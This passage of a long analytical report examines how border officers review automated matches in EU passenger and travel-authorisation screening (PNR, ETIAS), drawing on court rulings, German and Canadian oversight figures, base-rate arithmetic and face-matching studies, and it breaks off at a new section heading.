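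For record matches, the authority that made the entry holds the information the reviewer lacks. The National Unit learns who supplied the data, so the officer knows whom to ask, but it doesn't learn the reasons for the entry. A German officer who sees that Italy made an entry in 2024 may not know whether a court convicted the person or an informant mentioned him. Europol may also have received the information second-hand. In January 2024, Statewatch noted that Europol wanted permission to use data from non-EU states to assess travel applications. A reviewer in Lisbon could then be two steps away from the police force that knew why the name was entered.

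In a report to the European Parliament and the Council published on 31 March 2026 and quoted by Statewatch, Frontex also warned of a growing risk that its data protection impact assessment for ETIAS would not be ready. Such an assessment normally sets out who uses which data and with what safeguards. Frontex blamed part of the uncertainty on the Commission, which had not issued legal guidance due in 2024.

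### Self-learning systems

For some systems, the information a reviewer needs may not exist. The CJEU considered this possibility in *Ligue des droits humains*, when it barred PNR systems that can change their own assessment process without human intervention. Its first argument, in paragraph 194, is that the PNR Directive requires the criteria to be "pre-determined". If a system revises the criteria or their weights itself, nobody has determined them in advance.

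*Algorithmic immigration control?* (Mohay, 2025) sets out a second argument from paragraph 195. Systems of this type are opaque, so it might be impossible to find out why the program reported a particular passenger. An officer who cannot learn the reason for a match cannot judge whether it was a good reason, and the individual review that the directive requires becomes pointless. A Verfassungsblog (2023) commentary on the judgment stresses that opacity may also deprive passengers of effective judicial protection.

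The scope of the ban is open to dispute. Mohay writes that it can be read as a de facto ban on machine learning in the EU's security systems, but the wording of paragraph 194 is narrower. An authority could train a model on past travellers, freeze it and have officials approve it before use. Paragraph 194 might permit this model because it would not change without human intervention. But if the model combined two hundred pieces of information in a way that nobody could explain, the reviewer still could not tell why it had produced a match, and the reasoning in paragraph 195 would count against it.

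Machine learning need not make a match harder to review. Analysts might use it to search old travel data for patterns, discard most of what it finds and write a short rule about age, city and occupation. An officer could read that rule like any other, but she would still need the evidence behind it, because a pattern in old data may be a coincidence. Whether someone can tell the reviewer why a particular applicant matched is a better test of a system than whether it used machine learning.

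Researchers and Frontex disagree about whether ETIAS will use machine learning. Mohay reports that Frontex told researchers the system would rely on "filtering queries" and use neither machine learning nor AI. Derave and colleagues argued that machine learning was likely, and Musco Eklund found their argument convincing. *Data Protection and Machine-Learning-Supported Decision-Making at the EU Border* (2022) also reports evidence that the authorities planned to use machine learning for ETIAS risk assessments. More recently, according to Statewatch, eu-LISA announced that AI would be permitted in ETIAS, and the legal scholar Niovi Vavoula warned that "all options are open".

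These accounts may be compatible. "Filtering queries" describes how the system would compare an application with a rule, but not how Frontex's analysts would find the traits in the rule. Article 33 doesn't resolve this either, because it calls the screening rules "an algorithm enabling profiling", which could describe a learned model or a fixed list of traits. The agencies would not release the documents that might settle the question.

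A record match in ETIAS can also rest on a prediction. According to the 2022 paper on machine learning at the border, risk assessments can lead an authority to put someone on a terrorist watchlist. The officer who reviews that person's ETIAS application would see an ordinary record match and might assume that somebody had established a fact about the person. This is another reason to show the officer why an authority made an entry.

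### What a cleared reviewer could see

The authorities have a strong case for keeping the details behind a match from the public. ETIAS applicants declare their own occupation, education and city of residence. If Frontex announced that it was looking for bar workers from Novi Sad, a drug ring's courier could call herself a student, and the ring could start recruiting in Belgrade. For entries based on intelligence, the date and subject of a tip can be enough to identify the informant, and a foreign service might stop sharing information if it circulated among the National Units of 30 countries.

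Neither argument justifies withholding most of the list from an officer with a security clearance. The facial images, their quality, the threshold and the error rate do not expose any informant. A risk rule is sensitive because knowing it helps people evade it, but the reviewer is not trying to evade it. An officer might leak or sell a rule, and that risk grows with the number of people who can see it. Authorities could limit the risk by showing a rule only with the files it flagged and logging each time an officer opens one.

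To protect its sources, the authority behind an entry could give the reviewer only a summary containing the allegation, its date, the type of source, and the authority's confidence in both the identity and the allegation. The summary could omit an informant's name, which would rarely help the reviewer. The authority could also name a contact who would answer questions. If it refuses to share even a summary, the officer can check only the traveller's identity, and the file should make clear that nobody at the National Unit assessed the reasons for the entry.

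Some items could even be public. Publishing the overall error rate of the ETIAS risk rules would not help anyone avoid them. Publishing a rule that Frontex had withdrawn several years earlier would not help either, unless Frontex planned to bring the rule back.

Canada has shown that outsiders can inspect secret rules. For its *Review of Air Passenger Targeting by the Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA)*, the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency examined all the automated risk rules in use on 26 May 2021 and watched a live demonstration of the system. The published report discusses the rules' weaknesses with the traits blacked out. Showing rules to one review body is easier than showing them to officers across Europe, but those officers would need to see only the rules behind the files they were reviewing.

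### What EU rights and data protection bodies ask for

ETIAS has its own advisory body on these questions, the Fundamental Rights Guidance Board. According to Frontex's *ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board*, its five members come from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the European Data Protection Board, FRA, Frontex's fundamental rights office and a forum that advises Frontex on fundamental rights. The Guidance Board makes recommendations to the ETIAS Screening Board, which may also ask the Guidance Board's members for an opinion on the risk rules.

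Statewatch reports that the Guidance Board's first guidance note, on discrimination, includes "nationality" and "country and city of residence" among its examples of prohibited indicators, because they can stand in for race or ethnic origin. The note gives the example of an applicant from Detroit, where about 80% of the population is African American. A rule aimed at Detroit could expose her to racial bias even if nobody in the system knew her race.

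This is hard to reconcile with the regulation, which lets Frontex use both traits, as a table in Statewatch's *‘Travel intelligence’* shows. The Guidance Board presumably objects to rules that rely mainly on these traits. If it wants to exclude them altogether, an advisory note cannot oblige Frontex to give up traits that the legislators expressly allowed. In either case, a reviewer has to see the whole rule to notice the problem. If the screen shows only "illegal immigration risk", the reviewer won't see that the rule mentions "Detroit".

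The Guidance Board's second note, which the EDPS announced in early November 2025, covers an applicant's right to an effective remedy. In *Protecting Applicants' Rights Ahead of ETIAS Launch*, Riehle (2025) reports that the Board calls for clear reasons, access to files, and transparency when a decision relies on sensitive data or algorithmic profiling. The officer has to know the reasons before the traveller can receive them. A National Unit that has never seen the evidence behind a rule cannot give Elena a clear reason for applying it to her.

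FRA also presented a project on the risk of discrimination in the ETIAS algorithm to the Guidance Board and contributed to training sessions that Frontex organised, according to eucrim's *First Report of ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board Available*. In June 2025 the Guidance Board discussed the criteria for assessing risk indicators before use, according to FRA's *ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board meets*. In April 2026 it discussed evaluating the rules both before and after use, FRA reports. These evaluations could produce the evidence for a rule and its error rate, the two items that reviewers are most likely to lack. Mohay argues that the legislators should have expressly required the Guidance Board to evaluate the algorithm regularly and propose changes where necessary.

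### Whether Canadian officers recorded their reasons

No one can inspect ETIAS files yet because the system has not started, but the Canadian review examined what officers write down in practice. Canada's border agency received data on 33.9 million inbound travellers in 2019–20 and selected passengers for a closer look in two ways. In the automated method, a computer compared everyone's data with the risk rules. In the manual method, officers chose flights and then passengers, relying on what NSIRA calls a personal "mental model" of a high-risk traveller.

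After either kind of selection, an officer searched databases and social media and sometimes consulted other agencies. If this research removed the original concern, the officer dropped the case. Otherwise the officer issued a notice, called a "target", for border guards at the airport to send the passenger for further examination. This default reverses the burden that the CJEU placed on PNR reviewers, who need grounds for suspicion before they forward a match. It also makes the original reason for selection especially important, because an officer cannot remove a concern without knowing what it was.

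For the manual method, NSIRA could not determine why officers had first selected particular passengers, because the officers had not recorded their reasons. The agency's notebook policy required officers to record all information about their activities, but its targeting policy and procedures did not specify which steps to document or what to write. NSIRA had to work backwards from the targets, which was of limited help because only 15% of the passenger selections for a full assessment in 2019–20 led to a target.

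The targets were often vague. NSIRA sampled 59 that officers had issued after manual selection in early 2021. All of them cited the immigration act or the customs act, but NSIRA could clearly infer the suspected offence in only 29 and determine that it was terrorism or a serious transnational crime, the purposes for which Canadian regulations allow the use of PNR data. Officers may have had good reasons to target the other 30 passengers, but NSIRA could not establish this from the files.

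The automated method left better records, because staff had to complete a template for each rule. All the rules served purposes that the customs act allows, but at least 28 lacked an explanation of how the suspected conduct amounted to an offence serious enough for the regulations. At least 20 listed three or more grounds for refusing entry with no explanation of why each was relevant. The border agency had plenty of intelligence but had not compiled it in a way that consistently justified each trait or showed that the trait was still a reliable sign of risk.

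The sample of 59 is limited as evidence about human review because officers selected those passengers themselves, not from automated matches. Officers kept better records when a form required specific information than when a general policy required them to write everything down. This comparison is still useful because reviewing an automated match depends on an officer's judgement in much the same way as manual selection, and the review could go unrecorded just as easily.

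NSIRA also found that the national security rules, taken together, concentrated on one profile of passenger, defined by characteristics related to grounds on which Canadian law prohibits discrimination. Each rule combined its own set of traits and looked specific, so no reviewer could have seen the pattern in a single file without being able to compare all the rules.

The border agency accepted NSIRA's recommendation to document its selections well enough for others to verify that they were lawful. NSIRA also recommended that the agency have information or intelligence to justify every trait it uses, and keep that justification up to date.

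ETIAS will require officers to write something when they refuse an applicant. Derave and colleagues had read the 2018 regulation as letting a National Unit name a ground for refusal without explaining it. Under later rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the system will not generate a refusal form until someone has completed the field for relevant facts and additional reasoning. It will presumably accept a statement as vague as "applicant poses a security risk".

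A later inspector would also need to know what the officer saw. Frontex can revise and delete risk indicators, so a file that refers only to "rule 17" may be useless two years later. The system would have to keep the version of the indicator that flagged the applicant, and the evidence and error rate shown on the officer's screen at the time. For its audit, Canada's Office of the Privacy Commissioner examined officers' notes, the results of their database checks, the targets they issued and the reports that border guards wrote after meeting the passengers. With all four kinds of record, an auditor can compare an officer's reasons for stopping someone with what the border guards then found.

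## How many matches are false and how many a review can catch

Measuring how often officers get matches right requires counting results over thousands of files, because a single file can show only what an officer saw and wrote about one match. Authorities publish a few such counts, but the counts measure different things.

### The published counts

The figure of at least five false matches in every six people flagged is based on the reviewers' own decisions and comes from a working document that the European Commission (2020) attached to its review of the PNR Directive. It covers 2018 and 2019 and combines database matches with risk-rule matches, according to paragraph 106 of the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). It therefore cannot show whether one kind of match was much less reliable than the other.

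Germany has newer figures because members of parliament from the Left party regularly ask for them. The federal government (Bundesregierung) reports in *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026) that the German unit processed the bookings of about 177 million passengers in 2025, counting frequent flyers more than once. Staff reviewed every case the computer produced. The government's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) gives the comparable numbers for 2024.

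| Year | Cases from databases | Cases from risk rules | Cases passed on after review | Share passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 207,409 | 6,831 | 89,982 | 42% |
| 2025 | 242,427 | 4,615 | 100,406 | 41% |

German reviewers thus passed on about two cases in five, while the Commission's figure implies that reviewers across the EU accepted at most one person in six. This difference doesn't show that German software is better, because the share depends on how hits are counted. For 2023, the Bundesregierung's *Aktueller Stand der Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland und in der Europäischen Union* gives 383,778 hits and 68,856 cases passed on, an apparent share of 18%. But one passenger on one flight can set off several hits, and from 2024 the government grouped these into a single case, which at least partly explains the apparent rise to 42% that year.

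The cases that reviewers did not pass on may also have included correct matches. Since February 2023 the German unit has applied the CJEU's requirement of an objective link between the offence and air travel, so a reviewer could correctly identify a wanted man and still withhold the match because his offence has no such link. That case would presumably count as dismissed, as would a false match with someone who shares his name.

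Little can be learned about risk rules from the German figures, because the rules produced fewer than 2% of the cases in 2025. The government does not say how many of those 4,615 cases its reviewers passed on, and they could have rejected every one without visibly changing the total.

For ETIAS, there is only a forecast so far. According to the official ETIAS website, the computer should approve about 97% of applications automatically, leaving about 3% for officers to process. That 3% includes applications with true matches as well as false ones.

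Screening units send only a small fraction of passengers' data to the police. This shows that screening leaves most passengers alone, which matters, but it does not show that the units picked out the right people. In Germany the fraction was about 0.06% in 2025, and it would have been just as small if half of the 100,406 cases had been mistakes. According to eucrim, the Commission's review cited the small fraction as grounds for concluding that PNR screening finds high-risk travellers without impinging on honest ones.

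### Why rare targets produce mostly false matches

Suppose a million passengers fly into a country and 20 of them are drug couriers unknown to the police. A risk rule flags 18 of the 20, which would be an unusually good result. It also flags one in every thousand of the other passengers, or about 1,000 people. The reviewers receive about 1,018 matches, of which 18, or 1.8%, are true.

The rule flags a very small share of innocent passengers, but there are so many of them that they still outnumber the couriers among the matches. For one in six matches to be true, the rule could flag only 90 innocent people, or about one in 11,000. That is hard to achieve with the kinds of traits national authorities described to the European Commission, such as a booking through a travel agency that traffickers use, an unusually long and expensive route, or luggage that doesn't suit the length of the trip.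 Many innocent passengers also take a longer route to visit relatives or pack the wrong amount for their trip.

The share of true cases among all the people screened is called the base rate, and people who ignore it tend to overestimate how likely a match is to be correct. In *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Christian Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula criticise the CJEU for never addressing this problem, although it came up at the hearing. They also point out that the Court did not say how many false matches would make a system disproportionate. EDRi goes further, arguing that if an error rate above 80% still counts as "some margin of error", there is no real limit on how inaccurate an automated analysis may be, as long as somebody reviews the results.

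EDRi is right about the missing limit, but less convincing when it treats the five-in-six figure as proof that the screening does not work. In the example, a flagged passenger is almost 900 times as likely to be a courier as a passenger chosen at random, which is useful to the police. Whether the rule is acceptable depends on what happens to the 1,000 others. They lose privacy if an officer clears them from a desk in ten minutes each, but the harm is much greater if border guards search them all.

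Record matches are usually more likely to be correct before review, particularly when they rest on a passport number rather than a name. The German cases come almost entirely from database comparisons, which may help explain why reviewers accepted so many of them.

### What a review can achieve

How many confirmed matches are true depends on three quantities. Let $p$ be the share of automated matches that are true, $t$ the share of true matches that the reviewer confirms, and $s$ the share of false matches that the reviewer clears. The share of confirmed matches that are true is then

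$$\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)(1-s)}$$

The top line counts the true matches that the reviewer confirms. The bottom line adds the false ones that the reviewer confirms by mistake.

Suppose that one match in six is true ($p=1/6$), and that the reviewer confirms 90% of true matches ($t=0.9$) and clears 80% of false ones ($s=0.8$). Only $p$ is connected to a published figure, and the other two values are assumptions. Out of 600 matches, 100 are true and 500 are false. The reviewer confirms 90 of the true matches and clears 400 of the false ones, which leaves 100 wrongly confirmed. The police therefore receive 190 names, of which only about 47% are right, even though the reviewer cleared most of the false matches.

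Recognising true matches better would hardly help. Even if the reviewer confirmed all 100, the share of confirmed matches that are true would rise only to 50%. To reach 90%, she could wrongly confirm no more than 10 of the 500 false matches, so $s$ would have to be 0.98. If the authority instead tightened the search until half of the matches sent to her were true, 82% of the matches she confirmed would be true with $s$ still at 0.8, but the search would miss more true matches.

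Another option is to have a second officer with the same abilities check the 190 confirmed matches. She would accept 81 of the 90 true ones and 20 of the 100 false ones, so about 80% of the final list would be right. This assumes that the two officers make their mistakes independently. If the first officer accepted a false match because the birth dates were identical, the second may well accept it too.

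It seems plausible that an officer could reach 98% when comparing two passport numbers side by side, but measured accuracy on unfamiliar faces is often much lower.

### What the official figures leave out

Because the Commission's figure counts wrongly confirmed matches among the successes, it is compatible with very different levels of performance. Suppose again that a unit receives 600 matches, clears 500 and confirms 100, which gives exactly five in six:

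| True matches received | False matches received | True matches confirmed | False matches confirmed | Share of confirmed matches that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 489 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| 50 | 550 | 45 | 55 | 45% |
| 0 | 600 | 0 | 100 | 0% |

Reviewers confirm 90% of the true matches in the top two rows, and the bottom row has no true matches. All three units would report the same result. The bottom row is unrealistic because PNR matches have led to arrests, but readers cannot tell the top row from the middle one using the five-in-six figure alone.

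This also means that the true value of $p$ is unknown. The worked example used 1/6, which assumes that the reviewers were always right. They may have confirmed false matches, which would make $p$ lower than 1/6, or cleared true ones, which would make it higher.

The Commission did examine whether review existed, and found that all member states had written the duty to verify matches into law and that their computer systems and internal procedures required staff to do so. These requirements are necessary, but a unit in any row of the table could meet them.

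### How to measure reviewers' mistakes

The most direct way to measure $t$ and $s$ is to plant test cases. An authority invents travellers whose correct result it knows, mixes them into the normal queue and records what officers decide. Airports already test baggage screeners in a similar way, using software that inserts fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags.

Planted cases have to be numerous and realistic. In a test with 50 false matches, a reviewer whose real success rate is 98% will make one mistake on average, but she could easily make none or three, and so could a colleague whose real rate is 95%. An authority would need roughly 1,000 test cases to tell those two rates apart reliably, which is feasible for a whole unit but not for each officer. Planted cases also test only for the mistakes their designers thought of. For risk-rule matches, the authority can test whether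 an officer noticed an employment contract, but not whether her prediction was right, because an invented applicant never overstays or goes home.

In a second independent review, another officer examines a sample of old cases without seeing the original decision. The sample has to include cleared matches as well as confirmed ones, or it will miss the wanted people whom a reviewer let go. If the two officers disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but they may also both be wrong when they agree, particularly if they relied on the same poor photograph or incomplete record. A presentation published by ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, lists regular audits of how applications are processed among the tasks of the ETIAS Central Unit. Those audits would be a good place for Frontex to include blind second reviews.

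Authorities can also follow up confirmed matches, and here Germany publishes part of an answer. Its statistics for 2025 list 12,819 measures in which officers met the passenger and established that he or she was the person named in an alert:

| Reason for the alert | Measures in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Targeted open check | 5,408 |
| Finding out where a person is staying | 2,848 |
| Police observation or covert check | 2,549 |
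| Arrest | 1,556 |
| Refusal of entry | 458 |

Of the 100,406 cases passed on, 76,204 came from alerts on objects, mainly travel documents, and the German federal government has no evaluation of what happened in them. The measures should therefore be compared with the other cases, which number about 24,200. If each measure belongs to a separate case, officers found the right person in roughly 53% of those cases.

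The remaining 47% are not all mistakes, because some passengers had booked a flight and never boarded it, a problem that the members of parliament raised in their question. Officers may have missed others in the crowd, and the remainder also includes any risk-rule cases, which have no alert to confirm. Some of the passengers may also have been the wrong people. The government doesn't publish how often officers met a passenger and found that the alert concerned somebody else, although that figure would be more useful for judging the quality of human review than any it does publish.

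Even a complete follow-up would cover only confirmed matches. If a reviewer dismisses a correct match to a wanted woman, she walks through the airport and no one records the error. Follow-up would also leave out refused ETIAS applicants.

The easiest measurement is the overturn rate, the share of automated matches that a reviewer rejects. An authority can calculate it for every officer and every risk rule from records it already keeps. If one officer rejects 20% of matches while colleagues who receive a random mix of the same cases reject 60%, a supervisor should find out why. The rate doesn't establish who is right, since the colleagues may be careless. If officers reject 99% of a rule's matches, the rule should probably be withdrawn, though the officers could also be rejecting correct matches.

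The German government lists the 83 rules in use on 13 October 2025 and the number of days each had been running, up to 1,393. It does not list how many matches each rule produced or how many of those matches reviewers rejected. No EU border authority appears to publish overturn rates by officer or rule, results from planted cases, or results from blind second reviews.

ETIAS will not necessarily fill the gap. According to Frontex's *ETIAS Central Unit*, the unit's annual report will give the number of authorisations issued automatically, the number issued after manual processing, and the number of refusals. It is unclear which figure will include authorisations that the system issues after the Central Unit clears a false match. If they count as automatic, the statistics will not show the errors that reviewers corrected. Article 84 of the ETIAS regulation lets authorised staff analyse outcomes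 by nationality, sex, age and occupation, so Frontex could publish much more without identifying anyone.

### Working time and deadlines

The German unit received an average of about 680 cases a day in 2025. In June 2026 it had 100 posts, all filled. If that many people had each spent 1,600 hours a year only on review, they could have given each case an average of 39 minutes. But some employees manage, write rules or maintain contact with other authorities, and the unit also dealt with 7,120 requests to search old passenger data. If only half the staff had reviewed matches, the average would have fallen to 19 minutes.

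That is enough time to compare two passport numbers several times, but not much when a common name matches an old foreign alert and the reviewer has to ask another police force for a photograph. The workload is also growing faster than the staff. The number of cases rose by 15% between 2024 and 2025, while the number of posts rose by about 8%, from 93 in October 2025 to 100 in June 2026. However, the government has introduced training to meet the CJEU's stricter requirements for checking individual matches.

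Reviewers cannot let difficult cases wait, because a result that arrives after the passenger has left the airport is of little use to border guards. According to the European Commission, airlines send PNR data 24 to 48 hours before departure. Thönnes and Vavoula doubt that officials facing thousands of false matches can engage with them meaningfully. The German average suggests that the number of matches alone does not make meaningful review impossible, but the workload is above average at busy times such as summer weekends.

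ETIAS has firmer deadlines. A Frontex vacancy notice describes the Central Unit's main task as verifying every flagged application within 12 hours. Staff who still have doubts after that check send the file to a National Unit. If the Central Unit used all 12 hours, the National Unit would have about three and a half of the usual four days left.

The number of officers needed depends on how many people apply. Suppose, for illustration, that ETIAS receives 30 million applications a year and 3% need manual work. The Central Unit would then have 900,000 files a year, or nearly 2,500 a day. It would need about 94 full-time reviewers at ten minutes a file, or about 280 at thirty minutes. If the forecast is too low and 5% need manual work, both staffing figures rise by two thirds.

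A yearly average also understates how many officers the unit needs at busy times, because a 12-hour limit prevents it from holding applications until a quieter month. On a day with 5,000 flagged files, checks of ten minutes each would take more than 800 hours and require over 100 officers on eight-hour shifts. With fewer officers, the unit would have to miss the deadline or shorten the checks. Because staff may forward any file they have doubts about, a tired officer can also pass a file to a National Unit without resolving the match, which delays the applicant and leaves the work to the National Unit.

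The load on National Units is harder to estimate because it depends on how many matches the Central Unit clears and which state is responsible for each application. France has created a separate office for the task, the national service for travel authorisation enquiries. A senior police officer headed its National Unit in 2024, according to Naro's *Les risques de l'utilisation de l'Intelligence Artificielle dans le règlement ETIAS* (2024).

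### Long runs of similar results

The formula treats $t$ and $s$ as fixed abilities, but they can change with the mix of cases. Psychologists have found that even people who are searching for something and know what it looks like overlook it more often when it is rare, a pattern called the prevalence effect.

In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested how the frequency of threats affects the share that screeners detect. They had 125 newly trained American airport security officers search simulated bags for weapons and other threats. In most rounds, 5% or fewer of the bags contained a threat, and the officers received no feedback. In one round, half the bags contained a threat, and the officers learned after each bag whether they had been right. They detected a larger share of the threats in that round. When threats became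 rare again, they still did better than they had at the start.

The usual explanation is that people adjust how much evidence they demand. After forty harmless bags, a screener expects the next one to be harmless and needs a clearer sign before she stops it. Searching an X-ray image is different from comparing two records, so the effect may differ in size. But a reviewer of matches is similarly tempted to demand more or less evidence depending on what she usually sees.

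If nearly all her matches are false, she will become quick to clear them, and $t$ falls. In the example with 600 matches, a drop from 0.9 to 0.7 would make her let 30 of the 100 right people go instead of 10. If nearly all her matches are true, she will become quick to confirm them, and $s$ falls. That error is harder to notice. Suppose 570 of 600 matches are true, and habit reduces $s$ from 0.8 to 0.5. With $t$ at 0.9, she confirms 513 true matches and 15 false ones. Her supervisor would be pleased that 97% of her confirmed matches are right, but she has missed half of the 30 false matches.

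In ETIAS, the same application could be affected by both habits. If most matches that reach the Central Unit are false, its officers will get used to clearing them. The National Units will receive fewer matches, a larger share of them true, and their officers may get used to confirming them. An innocent applicant whose match the Central Unit does not clear would then reach a reviewer who has learned to expect matches to be correct.

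Planted cases could help with this as well as measure it. An authority could regularly give officers a short series in which true and false matches are equally common, and tell them the correct answer after each. The American officers improved after such a round, but the experiment tested them soon afterwards, so it cannot show how long the benefit lasts. Reviewers rarely receive feedback otherwise. In Germany, for example, nobody evaluates what happens after an officer passes on a match for a stolen passport.

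## How well people check faces and fingerprints

A reviewer who receives a biometric match has to decide whether two faces or two fingerprints belong to the same person. Psychologists have measured how often people get this right from the images alone. Seeing the computer's answer can change what a reviewer decides, but unaided accuracy comes first because a reviewer who cannot tell two strangers apart is unlikely to notice that the computer has confused them.

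### Why strangers' faces are hard to compare

People are extremely accurate with faces they know. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) reports that they do much worse with strangers, and that participants in experiments are often surprised by how much worse. A woman's friends have seen her tired, tanned and with different haircuts, and have learned which of her features stay the same. A border guard who has never met her has only one photograph to compare with her face. If her jaw looks narrower than in the photograph, he has to guess whether she is a different woman or whether the difference comes from the camera lens or ageing.

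People misjudge up to 20% of face pairs even when both pictures are sharp, frontal and evenly lit, as Fysh and Bindemann (2017) note in *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, and more when the pictures were taken months apart or are of poor quality. Their *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018) reports three experiments that included pairs for which the computer gave no answer. Participants correctly judged 74–88% of these pairs when they showed the same person, but only 40–69% when they showed different people. Ability also varies widely. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams performing one-to-one face matching tasks* gives an error rate of 10–30% for the average observer, while some people make almost no mistakes and others do only slightly better than chance.

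The difficulty also depends on how the stranger was chosen. A man who wants to borrow a passport can usually choose only among a few friends and relatives, and even the one who looks most like him may not look much like him. Face-search software compares his picture with every face in a collection and reports the faces that score highest. In a collection of a million strangers, the closest match will probably resemble him more than most of his friends do. Reviewers of one-to-many matches therefore spend their time on lookalikes, and the resemblance gets stronger as the collection grows.

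### Passport officers and users of face-search software

White and colleagues ran their 2014 tests at the passport office in Sydney, where the officers had worked for more than eight years on average. Thirty officers sat at their desks while 34 students approached them as applicants. For each student, the officer's laptop showed a photograph of that student or another one for ten seconds, and the officer accepted or rejected it. The officers wrongly rejected 6% of the valid photographs and accepted 14% of the fraudulent ones. The conditions were fairly easy, because the photographs were only days old and the researchers had only 17 people of the same sex to choose from when picking each impostor.

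Two years later, the researchers compared 27 officers with 38 university students on pairs of photographs. Participants recognised 71% of the true pairs and 89% of the false ones. The officers took much longer than the students but were no more accurate overall. On a standard face-matching test, officers scored 79%, against 81% for the general population. Length of service did not predict accuracy in any of the tests.

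Nearly all the officers had taken a short course that taught them to compare faces part by part. White and colleagues suggest that years of practice did not help because officers rarely receive feedback. An officer who accepts an impostor's photograph will probably never hear about it.

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on the harder task of checking search results. Australia's passport office uses face-search software to find people who already hold a passport under another name. The software compared an applicant's photograph with more than a million others and returned the eight most similar faces. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the least similar face with an earlier photograph of the applicant. Participants then had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or say that none of the faces matched.

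Passport officers who checked about 60 such lists a day in their normal work answered correctly on 48% of the test lists, the same as a group of students and members of the public. The applicant was absent from half the lists, so answering "absent" every time would have scored 50%, though it would have found no frauds. The officers found some, but they also often picked out a stranger.

The two photographs of an adult applicant were taken nearly ten years apart on average, which helps explain why participants missed applicants who were on the list. That gap cannot explain their errors on lists that did not include the applicant. White and colleagues attribute those errors to the size of the database. Participants were also slightly more accurate with non-white applicants (52% against 48%), the opposite of what similar studies had found. This result is consistent with the database explanation.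 About three quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had more white faces to search and may have found closer lookalikes among them. The researchers had not designed the experiment to test this, and they offer it only as a possibility.

### False matches from current algorithms

Face recognition software improved greatly over the following decade. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues measured how well people catch the mistakes of four current commercial algorithms (*Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm*, 2026). The US Department of Homeland Security funded the research.

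The researchers started with passport-style photographs of about 2,000 people and ran about nine million comparisons across the four algorithms. For each algorithm they calculated four thresholds, at which it wrongly reports a match in one of every 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 or one million comparisons of different people. These thresholds divide the false matches into three bands by similarity score. Pairs in the lowest band count as matches only at the loosest threshold, one in 1,000, while pairs in the highest band still count as matches at the one-in-100,000 threshold.

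The researchers then recruited 801 volunteers and gave them no training in comparing faces. Each volunteer judged 12 pairs from one algorithm: three false pairs from each band and three true pairs. They answered on a seven-point scale, from absolutely certain that the photographs showed different people to absolutely certain that they showed the same person. They had no time limit and did not learn what the algorithm had concluded. The researchers counted "not sure" as "different".

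| Band | False match rate at the band's two thresholds | False pairs that reviewers accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 | 0.46 |
| Middle | 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | 1.70 | 0.41 |
| Highest | 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million | 21% | 1.24 | 0.18 |

(The 10% for the middle band follows from the published values of d′ and c.) Reviewers recognised only 67% of the true pairs.

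An error rate depends both on how well a reviewer can tell pairs apart and on how readily she answers "same". Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates the two. It assumes that each pair gives her an impression of similarity, that true pairs give a stronger impression on average, and that she answers "same" when the impression is strong enough. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impression from true pairs and the average from false ones, measured in standard deviations. Response bias, written c, is the distance of her cut-off from the midpoint between the two averages. If $H$ is the share of true pairs she accepts and $F$ the share of false pairs she accepts, then

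$$d'=\Phi^{-1}(H)-\Phi^{-1}(F),\qquad c=-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(H)+\Phi^{-1}(F)}{2}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. In the lowest band, $H$ is 0.67 and $F$ is 0.085. These correspond to positions of about 0.44 and −1.37, which gives a d′ of 1.81. A reviewer who only guesses has a d′ of zero. A positive c means that she leans towards answering "different", as the volunteers did.

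A reviewer cannot make up for low sensitivity by being stricter. To accept only 8.5% of false pairs, a reviewer with a d′ of 1.24, as in the highest band, would have to demand so much similarity that she recognised only about 45% of true pairs.

The simpler explanation for the fall in c from 0.46 to 0.18 is that the false pairs looked more alike. The calculation uses the same true pairs for all three bands, so $H$ stays at 0.67 and c has to fall whenever $F$ rises. Edakoth and colleagues describe the fall as a less conservative criterion, which might suggest that the volunteers relaxed their standard for the most similar faces, but they saw the pairs in random order and did not know which band a pair came from.

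The 67% for true pairs is worrying, since a reviewer with that score would dismiss one correct match in three. The earlier example of 600 matches assumed that a reviewer confirms 90% of true matches and dismisses 80% of false ones. With the volunteers' 67% and 79%, the reviewer would confirm 67 true matches and 105 false ones, so only 39% of confirmed matches would be right, compared with 47% in the example. However, the 67% may be too low because the researchers chose the true pairs with the lowest scores above the strictest threshold. Volunteers may also have come to expect false pairs, since nine of every 12 were false.

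Other features of the experiment also affect the numbers. The researchers used the highest-scoring false pairs in each band, which made the task harder than it would be with typical pairs. The photographs were better than most that the authorities work with, which made the task easier. The volunteers compared two faces at a time, and checking a list of candidates would probably be harder. The combined effect of these differences is unpredictable, so airport officers may accept more or fewer false matches than the 8.5% and 21% found here. The rise between the bands is more reliable because it appeared with all four algorithms.

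Reviewers also did better with some algorithms than with others, although the algorithms had comparable error rates on their own. In the highest band, the published values imply that reviewers accepted about 17% of the false pairs from two of the algorithms, 24% from a third and 29% from the fourth. Edakoth and colleagues conclude that authorities should consider how well people can catch an algorithm's mistakes before choosing it. That is sensible, but the evidence for ranking these four is weak. About 200 people judged each algorithm's pairs, but they all saw the same three false pairs in each band, so a single pair of extraordinary lookalikes could put an algorithm in last place.

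### What a stricter threshold does

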